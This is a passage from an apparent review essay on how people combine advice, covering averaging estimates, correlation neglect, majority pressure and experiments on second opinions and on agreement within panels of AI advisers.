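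Picking one person's estimate can be much less accurate than averaging several. Soll asks students to guess how much money in nickels would fit in a large water bottle (the answer is $69). One student's guess, chosen at random, is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30.

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, studied how people use a second estimate alongside their own. They found that people mostly switch between choosing one of the two estimates and averaging them. The familiar finding that people move about a third of the way towards advice is therefore a mean of very different responses, not a compromise that people make each time. Participants favoured choosing, and most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

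Choosing one adviser can work better than averaging their advice, but only for someone who is good at identifying the better adviser. Suppose two systems make independent errors that average zero, and one system's typical error is twice as large as the other's. Picking one system gives a lower average squared error than averaging the two only if the person picks the better one more than 11 times in 12.

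People are also less likely to average two opinions when one is their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though both groups received identical feedback about past accuracy. Soll and Mannes tested whether this was because people know more of the reasons behind their own view, or because they think they are better judges than others. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the extra weight people gave their own estimates.

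### Why agreement makes people confident

In *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions*, Budescu and Rantilla (2000) proposed a model of how confident people should feel after hearing several equally good advisers forecast the same event. In the model, confidence falls as the perceived variance of the combined forecast rises. Confidence therefore depends on the number of advisers, how much information each has, how much of that information they share, and how far apart their forecasts are. Two experiments supported the model's predictions about which groups of advisers would make people more confident.

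*Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports three studies that varied how closely the information behind the advice was correlated. Participants should have been less confident when the information was largely redundant, but the correlation did not affect their confidence. It depended mainly on how predictable the event seemed, how much the advisers agreed and how sure the advisers said they were. Budescu and Yu attribute this to "system neglect", a tendency to react to signals while paying too little attention to the process that produced them.

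Ignoring correlation is worse than leaving out a detail, because correlated advisers also agree more. Under the assumptions behind the effective number of advisers, the error variance of the average answer grows as the correlation r rises. But the expected variance of the advisers' answers to one question (dividing by n − 1) shrinks, because it equals:

σ²(1 − r)

If the correlation between three advisers' errors rises from 0 to 0.5, the expected variance among their answers halves, but the error variance of their average doubles from 0.33σ² to 0.67σ², where σ² is the error variance of a single adviser. A decision-maker who assumed the advisers were independent and used the spread of their answers to judge the average's reliability would expect an error variance of about 0.17σ², a quarter of the true figure. So if panels differ only in correlation, people whose confidence tracks agreement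 will tend to be most confident in the panels whose averages are least reliable.

### More confidence in worse answers

Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky demonstrated this in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (2009). Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw estimates from three advisers, and could then revise their answers. On half the trials, the three estimates were a random draw from a pool of 100. On the other half, they were among the estimates in the pool closest to the participant's own. Participants could read in a heading how the estimates had been chosen.

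Estimates selected for being close to a person's own add little new information, because they are likely to share that person's errors. If a participant has guessed far too low, so have the selected advisers. Participants were more accurate after seeing independent, randomly chosen opinions, but more confident after seeing selected ones. When offered a bet on their final estimates, they took it more often after seeing selected opinions (58 per cent) than after random ones (42 per cent), according to an extract in Overcoming Bias's *Echo Chamber Confidence*.

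The heading told participants how the experimenters had chosen the opinions, so they seem to have known that the agreement was artificial, but it still made them more confident. The random opinions improved their answers more and should have raised their confidence too, but didn't raise it at all.

People can still reasonably treat agreement as a sign of accuracy when advisers are independent and share no bias. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated groups of such advisers with many mixtures of skill, and in every mixture, answers that converged tended to be more accurate. In six experiments, 1,197 participants in the UK inferred accuracy from agreement even when they knew nothing about the advisers or the difficulty of the task. They also inferred that advisers who agreed were more competent. The simulations support this too, but less strongly. For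 example, when advisers are about equally skilled, one in the minority has probably been unlucky rather than less competent.

Participants drew weaker conclusions from agreement when the advisers were systematically biased, so people do take some account of whether sources depend on one another. But Pfänder and colleagues acknowledge that the mental shortcuts people use to judge this miss many forms of dependence.

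### Counting the same evidence several times

People can make a similar mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, when several reports repeat part of the same information. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured its strength in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from reports based on four computers' estimates, which were independent and right on average. In one version, they saw the four estimates separately. In the other, they saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. The instructions explained how the reports worked.

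Suppose computer A estimates 200 and the other three estimate 100 each. The best answer is the average of the four estimates, 125. In the second version, participants see 200, 150, 150 and 150. They can still work out that the other computers each estimated 100, because 150 is the average of 200 and 100. But someone who averages the four reports gets 162.5. This gives computer A a weight of 62.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent, because its estimate is in every report.

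Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means treating the reports as independent. With 47 participants in each version, the median score was 0.05 when the estimates were separate and 0.68 when they overlapped. In the example, someone with a score of 0.68 would answer about 150. When higher stakes raised average earnings for the overlapping version from about €10 to €19, the median was still 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0.

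Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants could do the necessary arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way. Their beliefs changed considerably when the experimenters drew attention to the correlation and to the independent estimates underneath. This is encouraging for designers of tools that consult several AI systems. If three systems search the web and all rely on the same article, a notice that they share a source might stop some users from counting it three times. Users still could not correct their estimates exactly, as the participants could, because they would not know how much each system took from the article.

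Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in *Too Good to Be True – Individual and Collective Decision-Making with Misleading Signals*, tested how people handle suspiciously one-sided evidence, like the long run of positive tests on the Roman pot. Fake customer reviews are an everyday example. Suppose half of all products are good, and each review of a good product has an 80 per cent chance of being positive. Half of the sellers of bad products buy enough fake reviews to make every review positive, and the rest get honest reviews, each with a 30 per cent chance of being positive. A product with eight positive reviews out of ten is then almost certainly good, but one with ten out of ten has only an 18 per cent chance of being good.

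Participants in the experiment received signals whose correlation depended on the true state of the world, and they performed poorly overall. Groups differed only slightly from individuals in accuracy, so conferring with other people did not help much.

### Pressure from a majority

The best-known experiments on majorities used a question that participants could easily have answered alone. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) described experiments with 123 male college students, each placed in a group whose other members were secretly working with the experimenter. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and on 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer. The students gave that wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of those 12 rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less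 than 1 per cent of the time.

A single opponent had almost no effect on participants. Two opponents led them to err 13.6 per cent of the time and three led them to err 31.8 per cent of the time, but larger majorities increased errors little beyond that.

When one other member of the group gave the right answer, participants gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often. Their errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when one member dissented by choosing a line even further from the correct length than the majority's. Part of the benefit therefore came from breaking the majority's unanimity rather than from learning the answer.

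Larrick, Mannes and Soll (2024), in *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, write that Asch's studies left the impression that people conform too readily for groups to judge well. His participants had to contradict a room full of people aloud to answer correctly, so some probably went along to avoid embarrassment. A patient who reads three AI systems' answers alone has little reason to worry about fitting in, but she can still be swayed by the majority if she takes their agreement as good evidence. Pfänder and colleagues cite many experiments in which larger majorities had more influence, including some where people answered in private.

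### Does influence spoil a crowd?

A later study, *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), tested what happens to a whole crowd when its members see each other's answers. In groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, giving five successive estimates for each. Between estimates, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates and some saw neither. Those who saw others' answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Someone who consulted such a group afterwards would therefore have no reason to trust it more because of its greater agreement and confidence.

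Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* with a larger online experiment of 1,360 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their estimates twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in others one person was connected to everybody else. Estimates converged in the equally connected networks too, but the group's average became more accurate. In the networks with one central person, accuracy depended on whether that person's estimate pulled the others towards or away from the truth.

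Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people with more accurate first estimates, who tended to revise them less and so had more influence over the average. Yaniv and Milyavsky similarly found that more knowledgeable participants put more weight on their own answers. Stubbornness can therefore help a group if the people who know most are the most stubborn, even though many individuals would gain by listening more.

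In both experiments, influence made the answers more alike, whether or not they got better. This is another reason for a decision-maker to look at the answers advisers gave before they conferred.

### Which habits waste diversity and which exaggerate consensus

People lose the benefit of diverse advice when they keep their own first answer, ignore the estimates furthest from it, or pick one adviser when they can't tell which is best. They give consensus too much weight when they are reassured by agreement without considering why the advisers agree, count a source several times because several advisers used it, or give way to a majority because it is unanimous. Discounting an outlier contributes to both errors, because it removes a dissenting opinion and makes the remaining advisers look more united.

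The wasteful habits are easier to correct than false consensus. A person who takes the median of all the estimates avoids most of the damage from those habits without knowing anything about the advisers. No such rule can correct for false consensus, because the answers alone don't reveal it. The decision-maker has to learn how the advisers depend on each other and then act on that knowledge. Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that people can often do this when someone points out the problem, but the calorie experiment suggests that plainly stating it may not be enough.

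The most important habits probably depend on who is asking. A radiologist who has already read the scan has an opinion to defend and is more likely to dismiss a system that contradicts it. The patient has not formed an opinion, and the experiments on combining other people's opinions suggest that she will be more willing to use all the advice. Her main risk is that three matching answers will make her too confident, or that two matching answers will lead her to dismiss a third that differs.

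Most of these experiments used students or other lay people, small rewards and questions about dates, calories or lines, so the effect sizes may not carry over to medical decisions or to AI advisers. But the argument for diverse advisers depends on people both noticing when advisers agree and considering whether those advisers could easily have disagreed. Many participants in these experiments did not consider this without prompting.

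## A second opinion that contradicts the first AI

The smallest panel has two advisers, so when they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, there is no majority to follow. Suppose the patient's usual AI system finds no tumour, but she checks the scan with a second system and it reports one. The second result is a warning that the first may be wrong. Experiments with two advisers test whether people use such warnings to catch the first system's mistakes or just trust it less.

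### Three experiments with film reviews

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on second opinions, registering their measures and analyses before collecting data. Online workers in the US judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Each review came with an AI system's verdict, which was right for 15 of the 20. Participants did not answer before seeing the verdict, so overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when it was wrong, and underreliance means giving a different answer when it was right.

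The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's verdict, and three other groups also saw a second opinion from another worker. To get these opinions, Lu and colleagues asked 34 workers to judge the reviews without the AI, then picked the three who agreed with it most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. The second opinions that participants saw matched the AI's verdict on 77, 51 and 30 per cent of reviews, respectively.

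All three groups followed the AI less than the control group did, whether it was right or wrong. With the high-agreement workers, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants gained about 3 points of accuracy from the fall in overreliance (0.25 × 12) but lost about 4.6 from the rise in underreliance (0.75 × 6.1). Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the groups. If the two changes stayed the same size, second opinions like these would improve decisions only when the AI was right less than about 66 per cent of the time.

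Participants spent longer on each review when the second opinion came from medium- or low-agreement workers. Those who saw the low-agreement workers' opinions were also more confident in their correct answers than the control group was. No two groups differed significantly in their confidence in wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues also modelled individual decisions. Their estimates imply that a typical participant, judging a typical review, had an 87 per cent chance of following a correct AI verdict without a second opinion, and a 67 per cent chance when a high-agreement worker contradicted it. When the verdict was wrong, the chance of following it fell from 79 to 55 per cent. A contradiction therefore reduced people's reliance on the AI about as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

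More surprisingly, participants followed a correct verdict no more often when the second opinion matched it, and they followed a wrong verdict less often when the second opinion matched. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the rate of agreement to gauge the AI's overall accuracy, without working out whether it was right about a particular review. They point out that someone could exploit this by supplying contrary opinions to undermine trust in a reliable system.

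### How much the second opinions were worth

The three sets of workers differed in accuracy as well as in how often they contradicted the AI. A worker who agrees with the AI on 30 per cent of the 20 reviews contradicts it on 14. The AI is wrong on only 5, so at least 9 of those contradictions are mistakes. The worker is therefore right on at most 11 reviews, or 55 per cent.

Lu and colleagues report how often each set of workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. From these figures one can calculate how accurate the workers were and how much their opinions revealed about the AI's verdict. The last two columns give the changes in reliance compared with the control group, in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

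| Workers | Worker is right | AI is right when worker agrees | AI is right when worker contradicts it | Change in overreliance | Change in underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 72% | 80% | 57% | −0.26 | +0.14 |
| Medium agreement | 52% | 77% | 73% | −0.31 | +0.17 |
| Low agreement | 42% | 78% | 74% | −0.44 | +0.22 |

Since the AI was right on 75 per cent of all reviews, a contradiction from a low-agreement worker was almost no evidence against it. Yet these workers changed participants' behaviour the most. Their errors had a correlation of −0.37 with the AI's, so they offered more error diversity than an independent adviser would, but the workers were right less than half the time.

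A contradiction from a high-agreement worker was better evidence that the AI was wrong, but the AI was still more likely to be right than the worker. A participant could do better than the AI only by using her own judgment to decide between them. The workers who had judged the reviews without the AI were right 64 per cent of the time on average. A participant with that accuracy, whose errors were independent of the AI's and the worker's, would have been right on 76.7 per cent of reviews by siding with the majority of the three, compared with 75 per cent by always copying the AI. If the second opinion came from a medium- or low-agreement worker, she would have done best to ignore it.

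The experiment therefore left almost no room for accuracy to improve, so its null result is weak evidence about a second adviser that is as good as the first. Participants also could not easily work out who was right. They spent only about 5 to 8 seconds on each task, and a review of 280 to 300 words takes over a minute to read at 250 words a minute. Lu and colleagues accept that people might think harder when more is at stake, but say that working this fast is realistic for people who label data.

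### Human opinions with an AI label

The second experiment, with 516 new participants, tested whether the stated source of the second opinion matters. The second opinions were again the high- and low-agreement workers' judgements, but some participants were told that these came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. The label made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy.

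All four groups that saw second opinions had higher underreliance than the control group. All of them also had lower overreliance, except the group that saw high-agreement opinions labeled as AI. That group was significantly less accurate than the control group, as was the group that saw low-agreement opinions labeled as human. In the first experiment, second opinions had not significantly changed accuracy.

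The opinions labelled as another AI's were really human judgements, so the experiment shows how people respond to the label but not to a real second AI. The high-agreement workers did resemble a second AI in one respect, since their errors correlated at 0.41 with the AI's, close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine AI judges. But a real AI might misjudge different reviews than people do, and Lu and colleagues call for tests with real AI second opinions.

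### Second opinions on request

In the first two experiments, many of the contradictions were on reviews that the AI had judged correctly. If people have some sense of when the AI is wrong, they could avoid many of these contradictions by asking for a second opinion only when they have doubts. In the third experiment, the 336 participants saw the other worker's judgement only if they clicked a "Request" button.

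Only 31 people (34 per cent) in the high-agreement group and 44 (39 per cent) in the low-agreement group ever asked for a second opinion. Those who did asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, they asked on 51 per cent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the figures were 43 and 37 per cent. Even with both groups combined, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

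Lu and colleagues then compared the people who had asked for a second opinion at least once with members of the control group who were similar in education, age and other characteristics. Among those who consulted high-agreement workers, overreliance was 47 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for their matches, and underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, not significantly different from their matches' 69 per cent, and both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, at 75 per cent. Among those who consulted low-agreement workers, overreliance fell but underreliance rose.

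This is the most encouraging result in the three experiments, but also one of the least reliable. It comes from an exploratory comparison of 31 pairs of people. Those who press a button for another opinion may already be more sceptical of the AI, and matching on background characteristics would not correct for that. Underreliance also rose in the high-agreement group as a whole, even though two thirds of its members never saw a second opinion. Something other than the opinions seems to have played a part, perhaps because seeing the button made people think the AI might need checking.

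### Agreement and contradiction between equally good advisers

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that earlier studies confounded disagreement between AI outputs with lower-quality advice. In their own experiment, with 240 participants, an AI system assessed the prices of used cars from photographs and from written specifications, then merged the two assessments into one recommendation. Some participants saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the two assessments. To separate disagreement from advice quality, the researchers chose the cars so that the recommendation was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

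Agreement was therefore no evidence that the recommendation was right. Participants who saw the two assessments agree still followed the recommendation more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the assessments conflict did not affect their decisions.

This is nearly the reverse of the film-review results, in which people reacted to contradiction but not to agreement. One possible reason is that the car-pricing system settled the conflict by giving an overall recommendation, while the film-review participants had to choose between two opinions themselves. In both cases, people responded similarly whether the AI was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. In ordinary life, agreement is usually a sign of accuracy, so their participants may have applied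 a sensible habit where it didn't work.

Contradiction can also have less effect when the decision-maker has already answered. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The 16 available AI systems, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged in accuracy from 30 to 80 per cent.

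Teams with AI teammates did better than either people or AI systems alone. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer on 3.9 per cent of opportunities, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI suggestion on 1.7 per cent. But when one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from another AI on 64.5 per cent of opportunities. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and found that highly skilled teams were particularly prone to it.

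Keeping the first answer is more reasonable than that figure suggests. A team that agrees with one of the two AIs is in a two-to-one majority, and on an open-ended question two parties seldom reach the same wrong answer by chance. The 64.5 per cent also covers only cases in which the team was wrong, and omits those in which it kept a correct answer. When people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the model's confidence score was hardly better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and made teams 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

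### One model that contradicts itself

A single language model can contradict itself by giving different answers to the same question. In one experiment, 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Of the 42 people whose first answer differed from that of two or three matching passages, 40 switched to the passages' answer. When one of three passages gave a different answer from the other two, 71 per cent switched to the majority answer if it was correct and 69 per cent if it was wrong. Again, the contradiction made people more cautious but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

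Inconsistent passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that inconsistency improved scores on questions about the text when people read two passages, but not when they read three. Several participants said the inconsistencies had made them stop and think.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, had 19 people, mostly graduate students, rate GPT-4 once after seeing a single answer to a question, once after seeing ten answers, and once after seeing ten answers with similar passages highlighted. Seeing ten answers had no statistically significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss one. In interviews, some participants said they treated matching answers as confirmation. One said that after getting the same main answer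 every time, "I wouldn't even check Google." Others lost faith in the model when its answers differed, but one took the variety as a sign of knowledge.

One question was a logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira. A participant who checked the model's answer against the majority would have become more confident in its mistake.

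A model can also contradict itself within a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system that were right half the time. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at about half the total. When a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation, 83.3 per cent of people agreed with it. When the explanation contradicted itself, 69.7 per cent agreed, close to the roughly 73 per cent who agreed when there was no explanation. The inconsistency seems to have removed the extra trust that an explanation creates.

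The researchers had not planned these inconsistencies, which occurred in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right ones. They therefore could not test whether inconsistency would also make people less likely to accept a correct answer. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, addressed this with 604 participants by writing inconsistencies into both right and wrong answers. Agreement with Theta fell from 85 per cent for consistent answers to 62 per cent for inconsistent ones, while whether Theta was right had no significant effect on how often people agreed with it. The main analysis did not test whether the fall was steeper for wrong answers. Few people could answer the questions unaided, so participants had little besides Theta's consistency to judge by.

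Some interfaces show a model's second choice alongside its first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing both answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the 76 it had got wrong, where they most needed help.

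### What to do after a contradiction

The patient's two AI systems are probably closer in skill than the AI and the low-agreement workers were. Suppose each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.57, the average among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in Kohli's panel. They will contradict each other on about 18 per cent of scans. A contradiction should lower her confidence in the first system from 70 to 50 per cent, because each system will be right in half of those cases. Agreement should raise it only to 74 per cent.

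For her, then, contradiction is a much stronger signal than agreement, but switching to the second system's answer makes her no more likely to be right than keeping the first. The film-review participants could only choose between the AI's verdict and its opposite. Someone who can look for further evidence has a more useful way to respond.

The experiment with Theta suggests how much such evidence can help. Some answers came with links to web pages, which were mostly accurate. Among answers without explanations, adding links raised agreement with correct answers from 67 to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 per cent. A contradicting opinion did not have this selective effect in the film-review experiments. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that when Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for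 those who had links but did not open any. When Theta was right, the figures were 82 and 75 per cent.

People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain all of these differences. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened one. In an earlier part of the study, in which 16 people used ChatGPT freely, inconsistencies often prompted them to ask more questions. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla launched its first model before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and reached the right answer.

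## Unanimity, a lone dissenter and an even split in AI panels

On a yes-or-no question, adding a third AI system guarantees the patient a majority, either three to zero or two to one. With five systems, the vote can be five to zero, four to one or three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most direct experiment on how people respond to these votes. Their explanation of why several advisers should help was also part of the argument for diversity.

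### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and 260 of them took part in the main study. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind. Some predicted from a 1990s census profile whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered before and after reading advice from one, three or five AI systems in turn, and rated their confidence both times.

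The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by checking a profile's features one after another. The researchers trained many trees for each task and kept only those that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70 per cent), which left 30 to 36 trees per task. Each participant got a panel drawn at random from these trees and kept it throughout. GPT-4o turned the three features that most influenced each prediction into a short written explanation. Disagreement had been a sign of a worse adviser in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiments, but it was not one here, because all the advisers were equally accurate.

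Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time on average across the three tasks. On the income task, final answers were right 73.7 per cent of the time with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one (p = 0.012). On the dating task, the median participant scored 68 per cent with three advisers and 64 per cent with one (p = 0.002). The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, though the dating task came close (p = 0.064).

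These gains amount to about two more right answers in 50. Even with them, the typical participant in the dating task did slightly worse than someone who copied one adviser would have, since every adviser was right 70 per cent of the time.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that five opinions were too many to process. The procedure may have made this worse, because participants with five advisers had to read 250 explanations and pick out the features each one mentioned, in a session the researchers expected to last about 50 minutes. A patient who reads five answers to one question has a much lighter task. Each group also had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from five advisers, and it gives no good evidence that five are worse than three.

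### How participants responded to each vote

When a panel split, Tsuchiya and Baba counted the majority's answer as the advice. The table shows how often participants whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to the majority's answer. The first figure in each cell is for majorities that were right, and the second is for majorities that were wrong.

| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
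|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 90% / 79% | 54% / 58% | 59% / 68% |
| 2–1 | 46% / 40% | 31% / 25% | 37% / 35% |
| 5–0 | 99% / 80% | 68% / 42% | 63% / 56% |
| 4–1 | 80% / 49% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 38% |
| 3–2 | 31% / 32% | 22% / 16% | 24% / 33% |

With three advisers, participants responded much more to how the vote split than to whether the majority was right. On the income task, unanimity roughly doubled the rate at which participants switched to the majority's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The explanations seem to have given participants little help in spotting a majority's mistakes, so the advice could benefit them mainly to the extent that the vote was a guide to accuracy.

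The results for five advisers look less consistent, but some of them come from very few people. A participant counts toward the second figure in a cell only if they started with the right answer on a case where the majority was wrong, which seldom happens when nearly all the advisers agree. For reoffending at four to one and dating at five to zero, the standard deviation across participants is 0.53. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if no more than ten people contributed.

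A lone dissenter on a panel of five made participants less willing to follow the majority. When their first answer conflicted with the majority's, they switched 67 per cent of the time on the reoffending task if the vote was unanimous, and 38 per cent if one adviser dissented. On the dating task the rate fell from 65 to 42 per cent. On the income task it fell from 88 to 74 per cent, but this drop was not significant.

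On a yes-or-no question, if most advisers contradict the participant, an adviser who dissents from them agrees with the participant. The dissenter is therefore an ally, like the group member who gave the right answer in some of Asch's experiments. But an ally can help someone resist a majority even when the majority is right. On the reoffending task, participants followed correct majorities 35 per cent of the time when there was a lone dissenter, compared with 68 per cent without one.

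This reaction to dissent looks too strong. Votes of four to one and three to zero both have a margin of three, so they would be equally good evidence if the advisers were independent. Yet participants switched less often at four to one than at three to zero in every task:

| Vote | Margin | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
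| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

The same is true of two-to-one and three-to-two splits. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they are between different groups of people and the trees were not independent. But they fit the worry that people who see more dissent in a larger panel will trust its majority less than they should.

### Confidence and accuracy

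Tsuchiya and Baba measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the average before and after advice, with asterisks marking significant changes:

| Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3.90 → 4.41* | 3.66 → 4.06* | 3.86 → 4.26* |
| 2–1 | 3.47 → 3.26* | 3.69 → 3.46* | 3.58 → 3.36* |
| 5–0 | 4.16 → 4.59* | 3.57 → 3.91* | 3.81 → 4.30* |
| 4–1 | 3.65 → 3.87 | 3.61 → 3.62 | 3.50 → 3.65 |
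| 3–2 | 3.79 → 3.17* | 3.54 → 3.13* | 3.35 → 3.21 |

Unanimity always made participants more confident. One dissenter among three advisers made them less confident, but one among five did not. The effect of a lone dissenter may therefore depend on what share of the panel it represents.

When three advisers split two to one, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first answers in all three tasks, even though their confidence fell. When all three advisers agreed, accuracy rose on the reoffending and dating tasks but not on the income task, where first answers were already accurate. With five advisers, accuracy rose in all three tasks when the advisers split four to one, but in none when they split three to two.

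Participants who saw a two-to-one split received useful help but felt less sure of themselves, so judging advice by how reassuring it is can be misleading. In the calorie experiment by Yaniv and colleagues, participants similarly felt surer after seeing the less useful set of opinions.

### Unanimous panels had easier cases

Tsuchiya and Baba randomized panel size but not the votes. Whether a panel agreed depended on the profile, and trees are more likely to agree about a clear one. Participants seem to have found the same profiles clear. On the income task with five advisers, their confidence before seeing any advice was 4.16 on cases where the panel was later unanimous, and 3.65 and 3.79 on cases where it split. The gap was similar on the dating task but almost absent on the reoffending task.

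*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a study of seven-member AI panels that forecast asset prices, explains how agreement among advisers can mislead. Their forecasts will be close together for an asset with a stable price and scattered for a volatile one. The forecasts for the stable asset will probably have smaller errors, but so would a forecast that the price won't change. Agreement may therefore identify easy questions without showing that the advisers added anything.

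This is not a serious problem for the patient. If three systems agree because her scan is easy to read, their answer is still likely to be right. It is more of a problem for an experimenter who wants to know how agreement itself affects people. On many of the split cases, participants were less sure of their first answers, which should have made them readier to switch, yet they switched less. That suggests the split itself had an effect. But a participant who disagreed with a unanimous panel about a clear profile may simply have misread it, and would have switched readily after a second look.

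The data could help separate these explanations. Each participant had a different panel, so the same profile could produce a unanimous vote for one person and a split for another. Comparing those people's responses would hold the difficulty of the profile constant. Tsuchiya and Baba instead compared each participant's responses to unanimous and split votes, which came from different profiles.

They also ran many statistical tests. The large differences in switching between unanimous and split votes would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple testing, since most had p-values below 0.001. Only one of the 15 tests of how panel size affects reliance was significant, which is about what chance would produce, and that result would not hold up after correction.

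### Would it have been better to follow the majority?

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that high consensus fostered overreliance, and participants did follow most unanimous panels that were wrong. But anyone who trusts a panel will repeat its errors, so a fairer test of overreliance is whether participants would have done better by trusting the panels less. The researchers note that when the AI systems agreed, they were more accurate than people, and that following them raised accuracy.

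On the reoffending and dating tasks, participants seem to have trusted unanimous panels of three too little. When a panel disagreed with their first answer, they switched 56 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively, and they were at least as likely to switch when the panel was wrong as when it was right. Switching could therefore raise their accuracy only if the panel was right in more than half of these disagreements, and in that case switching every time would have raised it more.

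For some votes, one can estimate how well participants would have done by always following the majority when it contradicted them. Let q be the share of these conflicts in which the majority was right. Let a be the share of right majorities that participants switched to, and b the share of wrong majorities that they resisted. Their accuracy in these conflicts is then:

accuracy = qa + (1 − q)b

Tsuchiya and Baba report the accuracy, a and b, so one can solve for q, which is also the score of someone who always follows the majority. Someone who always keeps the first answer scores 1 − q. The results are rough, because the published figures are averages over participants, and they are too unstable to use when a and b are close together. The table covers the votes for which a and b differ by at least 30 percentage points:

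| Task and vote | Participants were right | Always following the majority | Always keeping the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| Income, 5–0 | 56% | 46% | 54% |
| Income, 3–2 | 56% | 32% | 68% |
| Reoffending, 2–1 | 47% | 64% | 36% |
| Reoffending, 3–2 | 45% | 63% | 37% |
| Dating, 3–2 | 38% | 67% | 33% |

The income task best supports the claim of overreliance. Participants switched to unanimous panels in 84 to 88 per cent of conflicts, although those panels were right only about half the time. Most people agreed with the panel on the clear profiles, so the remaining conflicts may have included profiles that misled all the trees in the same way. But switching did little harm, since keeping the first answer would also have been right only about half the time.

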